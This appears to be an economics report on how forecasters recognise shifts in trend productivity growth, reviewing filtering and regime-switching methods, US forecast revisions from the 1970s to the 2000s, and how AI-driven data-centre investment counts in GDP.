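Noise affects growth for one year only, while a change in trend lasts until another change offsets it. The forecaster knows from past data how variable each of them is, but can't observe either one directly. The best estimate of the trend then comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise, which in this case reduces to a simple rule:

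new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observed growth − old estimate)

The gain is the fraction of a growth surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in trend. It depends only on φ, the variance of changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise:

gain = φ/2 × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

If the trend hardly ever moves, φ and the gain are close to zero, and the forecaster should give almost no weight to one unusual year. The gain is close to one when there is almost no noise, and she should then treat the latest figure as the trend. Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 a year for the United States, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. With noise of 1.5 points, this φ implies that the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points a year.

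Suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and the economy then grows exactly 2.5 percent every year. After one year, the estimate of trend growth rises by 0.115 times the one-point surprise, to about 1.6 percent. The surprise shrinks as the estimate gets closer to 2.5 percent, so the estimate rises by less each year. It reaches 1.96 percent after five years and 2.2 percent after ten.

Edge and colleagues also tried a lower and a higher gain. The last column of the table shows how far the estimate would typically be from the true trend if the trend never changed.

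| Gain | φ | Estimate after 5 years | Estimate after 10 years | Years to half the adjustment | Typical error with a constant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 0.007 | 1.83 | 2.06 | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.115 | 0.015 | 1.96 | 2.21 | 5.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.219 | 0.061 | 2.21 | 2.42 | 2.8 | 0.53 |

*Trend growth jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Estimates are in percent and errors in percentage points, with noise of 1.5 points.*

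The highest gain halves the delay, but a forecaster who used it would often report half-point changes that had not happened. By comparison, a 25-year average like CBO's would reach only 1.9 percent after ten years if it counted every year equally.

Real data are also much noisier than in the example. If a recession in the third year held growth to 0.5 percent, the estimate would fall to 1.58 percent, lower than it was after the first year, even though the trend was still 2.5 percent.

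The right gain is uncertain because there have been few changes in trend to estimate it from. In an earlier study by Laubach and Williams, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gain included zero, so they could not rule out that trend growth is constant. Edge and colleagues add that their values probably overstate the best gain for a working forecaster, because they are based on revised statistics. First-published figures contain more errors, which is a reason to react less to them.

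The rule also treats changes in trend as permanent. If AI has a level effect, forecasters who use the rule will underestimate growth during the boom and overestimate it afterwards. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.0 percent for ten years, after which growth returns to 1.5 percent. The estimate is too low throughout the boom, reaches 1.85 percent just as the boom ends, and is still almost 1.7 percent five years later.

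### How small effects hide

A shift of 0.5 percentage points in trend growth would take about 36 years to detect if annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each year is independent of the others, and the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. Under these assumptions, the standard error of average growth over n years is 1.5/√n. For the shift to equal two standard errors, 1.5/√n has to be 0.25, so n is 36.

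| Rise in productivity growth, points a year | Years needed | Comparable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | Acemoglu's contribution from AI |
| 0.25 | 144 | Low end of the updated task-based range |
| 0.5 | 36 | |
| 0.7 | 18 | High end of the updated task-based range |
| 1.4 | 5 | US pickup of the late 1990s |

Even these estimates of the wait are optimistic. After 36 years, an economy whose trend had risen by half a point would have only an even chance of passing the test, because bad luck could pull the average down. If the forecaster had to estimate the old trend from an equally long record, she would need 72 years on each side of the change. Quarterly data do not help much, since average growth over a period depends only on where productivity starts and ends. The estimates also assume that each year's growth is independent of other years'. The wait is shorter if weak years tend to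 be followed by catch-up, and longer if weak spells persist.

The time needed to detect a change in trend growth falls with the square of the change's size, so large effects show up quickly. Growth of 15 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would be obvious within a year. But most of the task-based estimates imply a contribution too small to confirm from productivity statistics alone within a ten-year budget window. Finding only weak evidence of an AI effect in those statistics is therefore little reason to conclude that AI has no effect.

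### Two growth regimes

Under the updating rule's assumptions, a one-point jump in a single year would be more than five times the size of a typical change in trend, so the rule treats most of it as noise. French (2005) argues in *A Nonlinear Look at Trend MFP Growth and the Business Cycle*, a Federal Reserve paper, that filters of this kind handle abrupt changes poorly.

Kahn and Rich assume that productivity growth switches between a slow regime and a fast one, and they estimate the growth rates and the dates of the switches from the data. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* applies the model to data through September 2024 and estimates the two rates at 1.3 and 3.0 percent. The model outputs the probability that the economy is in the fast regime.

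As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the economy is in the fast regime, and productivity then grows by 3 percent a year. With noise of 1.5 points, growth of 3 percent is 1.9 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one, so each year of such growth multiplies the odds of the fast regime by 1.9. The probability reaches 27 percent after three years and passes 50 percent only in the fifth.

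If two other series gave equally strong and independent evidence, the odds would rise almost sevenfold each year, and the probability would reach about 70 percent after two years. Kahn and Rich therefore add pay and consumer spending, both adjusted for inflation and divided by hours worked. In standard growth theory, both measures follow the same long-run trend as productivity, because competition pushes wages up with output per hour and households spend more when they expect higher incomes to last. Kahn and Rich report that their technical paper found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change of regime and that the other series were crucial.

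Pay data may not help forecasters recognise a change in trend growth caused by AI. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay lags far behind productivity, so a model that assumes they move together could misclassify the boom as noise. The model also has only two fixed growth rates, and if AI raised trend growth from 1.3 to 1.8 percent, the economy would fit neither regime.

When economists rerun Kahn and Rich's productivity model on the data available at the time, it detects the 1997 and 2005 changes in trend growth within about two years, but its published readings were less reliable. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich reported that productivity was still on its high-growth path, although the model now dates the slowdown to 2005. The model had signalled a slowdown in mid-2005, when pay growth looked weak, but the signal faded after statisticians revised the pay data upwards. The model has also given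 false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic.

The Cleveland Fed put the probability of the fast regime at 41 percent in late 2024. A revision mattered here too, raising productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 points a year, and growth in spending and pay by even more. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a different regime model and finds a probability of 57 percent at the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. Capital deepening raises labour productivity but not TFP, so both estimates can be right. With data only through 1997, the same model shows rising probabilities that the computer boom had begun, but no certainty. Today's mixed readings fit the early stage of a boom, but they could also fit a false alarm.

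### Using many indicators

A forecaster can also try to remove the business cycle, which makes up much of the noise. In *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017) combine 28 indicators, including employment, factory orders, vehicle sales and business surveys. They estimate the cycle from the movements the indicators share and allow long-run GDP growth to change slowly. Surveys are especially useful because firms report whether business is better or worse than usual, so their answers have no long-run trend.

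They re-estimated the model for every date from January 2000 to mid-2015, using only the data published by that date. By the summer of 2010 it gave clear evidence that long-run US growth had fallen. Standard statistical tests for a break in average growth did not detect the change until mid-2012, although one of them dates the break to 2000. The extra indicators thus shortened a delay of more than ten years by about two.

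Consumer spending improved the precision of the trend estimate more than the number of series did. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' measure of uncertainty about long-run growth was 0.82 points with GDP and unemployment alone, 0.63 with five series and 0.64 with 28. It fell to 0.56 only when they assumed that consumption and GDP share the same trend, and expanding the set to 155 series raised it again to 0.63. More indicators show the cycle more clearly, but they don't add years of data on the trend.

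### Acting before the data move

All these methods use economic statistics and leave out the cause of a change in growth. A forecaster who has seen AI write software and prove theorems has information that past productivity figures don't contain. She should use it, and the theory allows her to. She can treat her knowledge of the technology as a starting belief and revise it as data arrive.

How far a forecaster should revise her estimate of trend growth depends on how sure she is that it has changed. If she sees a 30 percent chance that AI has raised trend growth by half a percentage point and a 70 percent chance that it has had no effect, she minimises her expected squared error by raising her forecast by 0.15 points. Raising it by the full half point would produce more than twice the expected squared error of leaving it unchanged.

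Computers show how such a judgement can go wrong. The Cleveland Fed notes that the information technology revolution began in the 1970s, during a productivity slowdown that lasted more than 20 years. A forecaster who raised her growth forecast in 1975 because of the microprocessor would have been wrong for two decades, even though she had judged the technology correctly. The early dip in the productivity J-curve makes this problem worse.

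A mistaken increase is also slow to correct. If the forecaster raises her estimate to 2.0 percent and the trend stays at 1.5, the updating rule takes nearly six years to remove half the error, as long as it would take to recognise half of a real change. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns governments against "spending against optimism". It notes that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a downturn, even without new technology. Waiting can also do harm. In the 1970s, policymakers who had not yet recognised the slowdown overestimated what the economy could produce, which probably added to inflation.

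According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He interprets this as the start of a "harvest phase" in which earlier AI investment raises productivity, though he says that several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm it. With a gain of 0.115, a forecaster who started at 1.4 percent would raise her estimate of trend growth by only 0.15 percentage points. Even if the trend had not changed, growth of 2.7 percent or more would occur about one year in five. Brynjolfsson's interpretation therefore depends mainly on his theory of how technologies spread, because one good year adds little evidence.

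Slow recognition can also affect growth. Edge and colleagues simulated an economy in which productivity growth rises permanently. If everyone recognises the change at once, interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn gradually, they treat the first gains as temporary, interest rates rise slowly, and investment and employment boom. GDP would then exceed the forecast by more than the productivity gain alone would produce.

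### Slow learning or stubbornness

A forecaster who recognises a change late may be making the best use of noisy data or clinging to an old view, and her errors can look much the same in both cases. In the example of a jump from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, a forecaster who follows the updating rule perfectly is too low every year. With a gain of only 0.03, her forecast would reach only 1.76 percent after ten years instead of 2.2, which is needlessly slow, but her errors would again all be in the same direction. Foerster and Matthes (2021) report in *Learning about Regime Change* that fully rational people also make biased forecasts while they learn which regime they are in.

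Economists often test for under-reaction by comparing forecast revisions with later errors. If growth still tends to exceed forecasts after forecasters raise them, the increases were too small. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applied this test to CBO's GDP forecasts from 1976 to 2019. It found no clear under-reaction at any horizon and significant over-reaction four and five years ahead. When CBO raised its forecast for growth five years ahead by 0.1 points, growth tended to fall short of the new forecast by about 0.15 points.

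Such a pattern looks irrational only if CBO already knew how the economy worked. Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who start in 1959 with weakly held beliefs about how much of each change in GDP is permanent, and who update those beliefs correctly as data arrive. After decades of learning, these forecasters still made errors much like CBO's. But Farmer and colleagues chose the starting beliefs to match those errors, so the exercise shows only that rational learning could explain them. Long-run growth is also constant in their model, so the simulation can't show whether CBO is slow to recognise a change in trend.

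*The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018) finds that official estimates of potential output respond gradually, and in much the same way, to temporary and permanent shocks, which is harder to reconcile with efficient learning. Ramey (2018) explains that potential output should not react to temporary changes in demand but should react fully to permanent changes in supply, and that none of the leading estimates does this. Treating the shocks alike, as the updating rule does, was the best forecasters could do if they couldn't tell them apart at the time, but if they could, they ignored useful information. For AI, this means that an official estimate of potential output could rise after a spending boom on data centres and also rise too slowly after a real gain in productivity.

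Individual forecasters change their views about long-run growth, though even frequent revisions can be too small. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual forecasts of 16 US economic variables from 1998 to 2016, at horizons of up to eleven years. Forecasters regularly revised their long-run views when their short-run views changed, and they took account of several variables at once, as a statistical filter that separates trend from cycle would.

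Forecasters also revise by about as much as they should in theory. Edge and colleagues found that a gain of about 0.10 best fits the changes in professional forecasts around the computer boom, compared with their estimate of 0.115. The clearest sign of excessive delay comes from the years after 2010. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found that professional forecasters were "very slow" to build weaker productivity growth into their long-run forecasts, even though their own model's estimate, based on data already published, had fallen well before. However, they designed that model after the slowdown had become a familiar problem, an advantage that forecasters in 2010 did not have.

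## How forecasters revised after 1973, 1995 and 2004

US productivity growth slowed around 1973, sped up around 1995 and slowed again around 2004. In the CBO paper *Labor Productivity*, Arnold (2007) estimates that trend productivity growth in nonfarm business was 2.6 percent a year up to 1973, 1.4 percent from 1974 to 1995 and 2.9 percent from 1996 to 2006. Forecasters at the time had to rely on early statistics, some badly wrong, and they revised their forecasts years after productivity growth changed.

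### The slowdown of the 1970s

The Council of Economic Advisers left the fullest record of long-run productivity forecasts from the 1970s. In 1970, according to Edge and colleagues, the Council put trend growth in output per hour for the whole economy at 2.8 percent a year. It cut that figure to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Over ten years, growth of 1.5 percent a year instead of 2.8 percent leaves output per hour about 12 percent lower.

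The Council made its first cut before the data clearly justified one. The updating rule, which treats 11.5 percent of each year's surprise as a change in trend, gave a trend of 2.7 percent in January 1974, slightly more than in 1970. A year later, after productivity had fallen in the recession, it gave 1.9 percent. But productivity usually recovers after a recession, so the Council had reason to wait. It published its next cut in 1977. Other economists took about as long. George Perry of the Brookings Institution was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academic economists began to agree on a slowdown only towards the end of the decade.

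Early statistics exaggerated the slowdown after 1973. Using the data available in January 1980, the updating rule's estimate had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since 1970. Using the data available in 2004, it would have fallen by only 0.6 points over the same period. Errors in the early data therefore moved forecasts in the right direction in the 1970s but in the wrong direction in the 1990s.

Forecasts of total GDP had larger errors. CBO (2002) found that its own five-year forecasts from the late 1970s overestimated growth by about 2 percentage points a year, partly because forecasters expected the productivity trend of the 1950s and 1960s to return. However, CBO presented those projections as targets for the economy and left out the recessions of 1980 and 1982, so the error overstates how badly forecasters misjudged the trend.

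In the 1980s, the Council was too optimistic again. In 1983, it began publishing projections of productivity growth in nonfarm business six to nine years ahead, and until 1991 they stayed between 1.8 and 2.1 percent. The updating rule gave between 1.0 and 1.6 percent over the same years. Politics may explain part of the gap, because an administration's projections include the expected benefits of its own policies. The Council did not lower its projection to 1.4 percent, the average rate since 1974, until 1992, three years before productivity growth picked up.

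### Why forecasts stayed low until 1999

Private forecasts are also available from 1992, when the Philadelphia Fed began asking participants in its Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) how fast they expected productivity and GDP to grow over the next ten years. It asks only in the first quarter of each year. Edge and colleagues compared the answers with the forecasts of CBO and the Council, and with what their own updating rule would have predicted.

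| Start of year | CBO | Council | SPF average | Updating rule, data of the time | Updating rule, 2004 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
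| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

*Long-run growth in labour productivity, percent a year. CBO and the Council forecast nonfarm business; the SPF does not specify the sector.*

In early 1997, more than a year into the boom, none of the three forecasts was higher than it had been in 1995. Forecasters had little reason in the statistics to raise them. In February 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8 percent in 1996 and by an average of 0.7 percent a year over the past ten years (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, 2007). The forecasts, at 1.2 to 1.4 percent, were already above both figures.

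A year later, the bureau put productivity growth in 1996 at 1.9 percent. A new survey of hours worked had lowered the growth of hours by 0.6 percentage points, and statisticians had also raised their estimate of output. By 2007, further revisions had raised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent. The errors were even larger over shorter periods. According to Arnold, the data that CBO used in January 1997 showed productivity growing at an annual rate of 0.3 percent from the end of 1995 to the third quarter of 1996. Ten years later, the estimate for the same three quarters was 3.1 percent.

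Productivity had also grown by only 0.22 percent a year from the end of 1992 to the third quarter of 1995, so the first good years of the boom looked like a return to the old trend.

The largest increase in forecasts came between early 1999 and early 2000, when the SPF average rose by 0.7 points. In late 1999, statisticians had revised the national accounts to count companies' software purchases as investment, which is included in GDP, rather than as a running cost like electricity, which is not. Because software spending was growing quickly, this raised measured GDP growth. The statisticians also adopted new price indexes for some consumer goods and services. Together, the changes in method added 0.4 points a year to measured GDP growth in 1987–1994 and 0.2 points in 1995–1998.

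The new methods therefore raised measured growth throughout the period, but more before the boom than during it. That autumn, the Philadelphia Fed asked forecasters how the revision had affected their long-run growth forecasts, and they reported an average increase of about 0.2 points. The updating rule's forecast rose more, by half a point that year, but 1999's growth of 2.8 percent accounts for less than 0.2 points of that increase. The rest came from revisions to earlier years.

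Accurate data would have prevented the dip in 1997, but forecasters who followed the rule would still have reacted slowly. Using the data as published in 2004, the rule would have given 1.7 percent in 1995 and only 2.0 percent in 2001. CBO's forecast rose by 1.4 percentage points over the same years. Much of that increase made up for a starting forecast that was too low, because the early statistics had understated growth for most of the previous decade.

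### Greenspan, Blinder and Gordon

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was the best-known exception to the consensus. Arnold notes that he raised the possibility of faster productivity growth as early as 1992, partly because of what companies told him. In a speech in February 1996, he said that computers and telecommunications would raise productivity in the next century and might do so before the end of the 1990s. Later that year, two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, showed that productivity growth was slowest among unincorporated businesses, whose output is the hardest to measure. This supported his view by suggesting that the official figures might be missing some of the gains.

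Greenspan correctly expected productivity growth to pick up but was vague about when. A forecaster who raised her estimate in 1992 because of his view would have seen almost no productivity growth for the next three years. His own staff did not adopt his view, and their forecasts of trend productivity growth stayed close to those of other forecasters.

In 1997 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. That was reasonable given the published data. Economists who studied computers had also found little reason for optimism. In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers had added only 0.2 points a year to output growth since 1980, because they still made up less than 1 percent of business inputs.

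Robert Gordon, who later argued that the computer revolution was mostly over, raised his estimate of trend growth from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003, just before growth slowed. In 2006 he lowered it to 2.1 percent for the next 25 years. Although he was one of the strongest sceptics about computers, his forecasts had risen along with everyone else's. Economists who disagreed about the technology could still make similar forecasts because they were all working from the same recent data.

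### What CBO added for computers

CBO moved in several steps. In July 1999, CBO (1999) raised its forecast of economic growth for that year and the next, and in January 2000 it made a large change to its ten-year productivity projection. The calculation in CBO's January 2000 outlook shows how an official forecaster can include a new technology without assuming that a boom will last:

| Component | Percent a year |
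|---|---|
| Trend since 1973 | 1.5 |
| New methods of measuring prices | 0.1 |
| Faster improvement in computers | 0.2 |
| Extra growth in capital per worker | 0.4 |
| Projected productivity growth | 2.2 |

*CBO's projection of potential productivity, which removes the business cycle, was slightly higher at 2.3 percent.*

CBO inferred the entry for better computers from how fast computer prices fell. Quality-adjusted prices had fallen about 15 percent a year from the 1970s to the early 1990s and 28 percent a year since 1995. Computers made up about 1.3 percent of nonfarm business output, and 1.3 percent of the extra 13 percentage points of annual price decline is just under 0.2 points.

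CBO included the capital deepening from computer purchases, but it added nothing for the large TFP gains that "new economy" enthusiasts expected in companies that used computers to reorganise their work.

Better computers and extra capital explained 0.6 points of the 1.1-point pickup in productivity growth since 1995. CBO thought the rest might be temporary because four years were too few to establish a trend. Productivity had grown half a point more slowly than its trend from 1992 to 1995, and a forecast that extended that weakness would have been far too pessimistic. GDP in 2010 would have been more than 10 percent higher if productivity had kept growing by 2.6 percent a year, as it had since 1995, than if its growth had returned to 1.6 percent.

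A year later, CBO abandoned this caution and raised its projection to 2.7 percent, above the growth rate it had considered too high to extrapolate. The first figures for 2000 showed productivity growing by 4.4 percent, but by 2004 statisticians had lowered this to 2.8 percent. CBO had therefore underestimated growth early in the boom because the first data were too low, and made its highest forecast near the market peak, when the first data were too high. The Council's *Economic Report of the President* (2001) put trend growth since 1995 at more than twice the 1973–1995 rate, which implies nearly 3 percent, but projected a more cautious 2.3 percent.

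CBO also changed its model. It began to count software and communications equipment as separate types of capital to better measure their effect on growth (Arnold 2001, *CBO's Method for Estimating Potential Output*). In another CBO paper, *The Role of Computer Technology in the Growth of Productivity*, Musick and Webre (2002) attributed the pickup in TFP growth after 1995 to computer manufacturing, except for a small part due to changes in measurement. They found no consensus on whether using computers had raised TFP elsewhere. They expected the contribution from computer manufacturing to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points a year, because companies had finished preparing their systems for the year 2000 and the first rush to build the internet was over.

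Later data changed this explanation. *CBO's Revised Method for Estimating and Projecting Potential TFP* (Arnold, January 2005) reported that revisions had cut the late-1990s acceleration in TFP roughly in half. CBO no longer needed its special adjustment for computers, which it had expected to shrink, and dropped it. But TFP had grown quickly since 2001, so CBO raised its estimate of trend growth by about 0.1 percentage points, to 1.3 percent, and expected the higher rate to continue.

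With the revised data, buying computers appeared to have added more to the rise in productivity growth than making them. Jorgenson and colleagues calculated that productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2000 than in 1973–1995. Investment in information technology contributed 0.6 points of the increase, efficiency gains in making the equipment contributed 0.3, and total factor productivity growth in the rest of the economy contributed 0.3. The last figure could include the gains from reorganising work that CBO had left out, but it also includes everything else that made other industries more efficient.

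### From deficit to surplus

Higher growth forecasts greatly improved the budget outlook. In January 1997, CBO projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007. By January 2001, it had raised its projection of potential GDP growth from 2.1 to 3.3 percent and was projecting a 2007 surplus of $573 billion, a change of $851 billion.

A rule of thumb from CBO's January 2000 outlook shows roughly how much the growth forecast contributed. If GDP grew by 0.1 points a year less than expected, the surplus would be smaller by about $1 billion in the first year, $21 billion in the seventh and $46 billion in the eleventh. The loss grows because tax revenue falls further behind each year and the government pays interest on the extra debt. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Under this rule, raising forecast growth by 1.2 points a year for the seven years from 2001 to 2007 adds about $250 billion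 to the 2007 surplus, or 30 percent of the change. This is only approximate, since CBO warns against using the rule for large revisions.

Much of the rest came from growth that had already happened. CBO had expected GDP to grow by about 2 percent a year in the late 1990s, but it grew by about 4 percent, so the new projections started from a much larger economy. Wages and profits, which the government taxes most heavily, had also grown faster than GDP. CBO had not foreseen this, and productivity growth alone does not explain it.

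CBO's growth and budget forecasts also reinforced each other. In its model, as Arnold describes it, a larger projected surplus raises national saving, which funds more investment and makes potential output grow faster. Faster growth then brings in more tax revenue. The model could therefore slightly enlarge an error in the productivity forecast.

CBO had warned about the risk in its January 2000 outlook. In one scenario, productivity growth fell back to 1.6 percent, health spending rose faster and the recent growth in taxes relative to income faded. By the end of the decade, the budget outside Social Security would run a deficit of more than $290 billion a year. In an optimistic scenario, the total surplus would approach $1.2 trillion. The government actually ran a deficit of about $160 billion in 2007, after tax cuts, two wars and a recession. Productivity grew quickly for most of those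 years, so weak productivity was not the main cause.

### The forecasts after 2004

Productivity kept growing after the technology boom ended in 2000. Its growth averaged 4.5 percent a year from early 2001 to the third quarter of 2003, according to Arnold, even as investment in information technology collapsed. Some economists suggested that companies were finally learning to use the computers they had bought in the 1990s. One survey of more than 500 large firms had found that computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity over five to seven years as they did at first. Others attributed the growth to stronger competition, or to companies getting more work out of their existing staff because uncertainty made them reluctant to hire.

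These explanations implied different forecasts, because gains from learning to use computers might continue for some time, but companies could not delay hiring indefinitely. Evidence available in 2007 gave some reason to doubt that the gains would last. Jorgenson and colleagues found that information technology accounted for 59 percent of productivity growth in 1995–2000 but only 33 percent in 2000–2005. Capital per hour worked had kept rising mainly because hours had stopped growing, rather than because companies were investing more, and the researchers expected that part of the gain to be temporary.

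Even so, they projected that productivity would grow by about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade, and saw little evidence that it would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. They built three scenarios by applying average growth rates from different periods:

| | Pessimistic | Base case | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period that supplies the growth rates | 1973–1995 | 1990–2005 | 1995–2005 |
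| TFP from making information technology | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| TFP from the rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Shift towards equipment such as computers | 0.86 | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Productivity growth | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.00 |

*Percent a year; the two TFP rows are contributions in percentage points. Growth in hours and in workers' skills is the same in all three.*

The choice of period determines most of the result. Jorgenson and colleagues did use some direct evidence about technology. In the mid-1990s, chip makers had begun introducing a new generation every two years instead of every three, and the industry's own engineers expected a return to three. But this evidence had little effect on the forecast, because the scenarios differ more in TFP outside information technology than in TFP from producing it. The researchers had no comparable evidence about where TFP outside information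 technology was heading.

Kishor calculates from revised data in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that nonfarm business productivity grew by only 1.3 percent a year in the decade after 2004. This is very close to the pessimistic scenario of Jorgenson and colleagues, although they used a broader measure that includes housing. Ten years of growth at 1.3 instead of 2.5 percent leaves output per hour about 11 percent lower.

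Other forecasters made much the same mistake. Jorgenson and colleagues collected eight forecasts for nonfarm business from 2006 and early 2007, including their own, all between 2.0 and 2.6 percent. The SPF's was 2.2 percent and CBO's was 2.3 percent. The forecasters agreed largely because they had all lived through the same decade, so the narrow range did not mean the outlook was fairly certain.

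By then, the slowdown had begun. Productivity had grown by 1.6 percent a year from the end of 2003 to the end of 2006, and new data had just lowered the estimate for 2005 and most of 2006 from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. Arnold judged it too soon to conclude that the trend had changed. Three weak years were poor evidence of a new trend, as three strong ones had been in 1998, but this time caution meant keeping a high forecast.

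### Increases that came late

Kishor finds that SPF forecasts have closely followed recent productivity growth and consistently missed turning points. The median forecast was about 1.5 percent from 1992 to 1998, but productivity grew by 2.1 to 2.7 percent a year in the ten years after each forecast. The median had risen to 2.5 percent by 2004, just before growth slowed. By early 2023 it had fallen to 1.3 percent, the rate at which productivity had grown in the decade after 2004.

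Although forecasters followed recent growth, they did not simply copy the latest figures. In early 1997, they expected growth about twice as high as the published ten-year average. They appear to have had a view of normal growth that changed slowly with new data, much like the updating rule's estimate.

Forecasters also seem to have treated productivity separately from the rest of the economy. In standard theory, faster productivity growth raises the return on investment and therefore real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Kishor finds that before 2010, the SPF's productivity forecasts and the real interest rates implied by its other forecasts tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. From 2011, the correlation was 0.61. Each period has fewer than twenty annual surveys, and real rates were falling for many other reasons, so the change may not mean that forecasters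 improved their methods. The link between productivity and interest rates still matters for budgets, because higher rates would offset part of what a government gains from faster growth.

The large upward revisions of 2000 came almost thirty years after the first microprocessor and more than four years after productivity growth sped up. By then, computers were making their largest contribution to growth, and investment in them was about to fall. Forecasters who waited for confirmation were partly right, since productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from early 2001 to the end of 2006, faster than any of the 2001 forecasts. But most of that growth came in the first half of the period, and CBO timed its forecast changes badly within it.

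| Period | Productivity growth, percent a year | CBO's ten-year productivity projection |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1995 to early 2001 | 2.5 | Rose from 1.2 to 2.7 percent |
| Early 2001 to late 2003 | 4.5 | Fell to 2.2 percent |
| End of 2003 to end of 2006 | 1.6 | Rose to 2.4 percent |

CBO had a good reason to cut its ten-year projection, which does not have to match growth over the next two or three years. It regarded the surge after 2001 as mostly a level effect, meaning a one-time rise rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate, and that view proved largely correct. But CBO later raised its projection, to 2.4 percent by January 2005, more than a year after the surge ended. The SPF average reached 2.6 percent in February 2004, about five months after the fastest growth ended.

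Any forecast that relies on past growth will tend to do this, because the average of recent years is highest when a boom has just finished. A longer average reduces the problem at the end of a boom but not at the start. A 25-year average of productivity growth, calculated from Arnold's trend rates, would have given about 1.6 percent at the beginning of 1995, the same as the SPF, and would have missed the boom just as badly. At the beginning of 2004, it would have given about 1.9 percent, which was still too high, but with an error half as large as the SPF's.

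## Separating AI's effect from other causes of recent growth

US productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the years before the pandemic, and generative AI came into use over the same period. A forecaster who wants to extend the faster growth into the 2030s needs to know how much of it AI caused. The definition is simple:

effect of AI = actual GDP − GDP in the same economy without AI

Economists cannot observe the counterfactual, which is the economy as it would have been without AI. They have to construct it from a model or infer it from comparisons between industries, and they have to account for how it would have adjusted. Without AI, the electricians who wire data centres would have worked on other buildings, savers would have lent to other borrowers, and the Federal Reserve would probably have set lower interest rates. Subtracting all AI spending from GDP ignores these adjustments.

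AI can raise GDP through spending and through productivity. Spending on data centres adds to growth only while the yearly amount keeps rising. Productivity gains take longer to arrive and matter much more for a forecast ten years ahead.

### Data centres in GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and then removing what foreigners produced:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

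Suppose a company builds a data centre for $9 billion, spending two thirds on equipment and one third on the building and its power supply. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates roughly this split for a large AI campus. Suppose also that 90 percent of the equipment and 10 percent of the rest are imported, about the shares that *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses for computers and construction.

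| $ billion | Investment | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network equipment | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Building and power supply | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Total | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Investment rises by $9 billion but GDP by only $3.3 billion. The foreign chips add $5.4 billion to both investment and imports, so buying them has no net effect on GDP. The chips still add to the American capital stock, and whatever the data centre later produces will count in GDP.

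Some early figures exaggerated AI's role in growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of GDP growth. That calculation did not subtract imported equipment. Furman also reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and extra growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the lost growth.

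By November 2026, he had built a proper counterfactual using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the American economy. No such model fits history exactly, so he first added a correction to every equation in every quarter to make the model reproduce the actual data. He then kept the corrections, cut data centre spending back to its 2015–2022 trend and solved the model again. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect.

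| | GDP, percent | Unemployment rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Data centres and AI stock market gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
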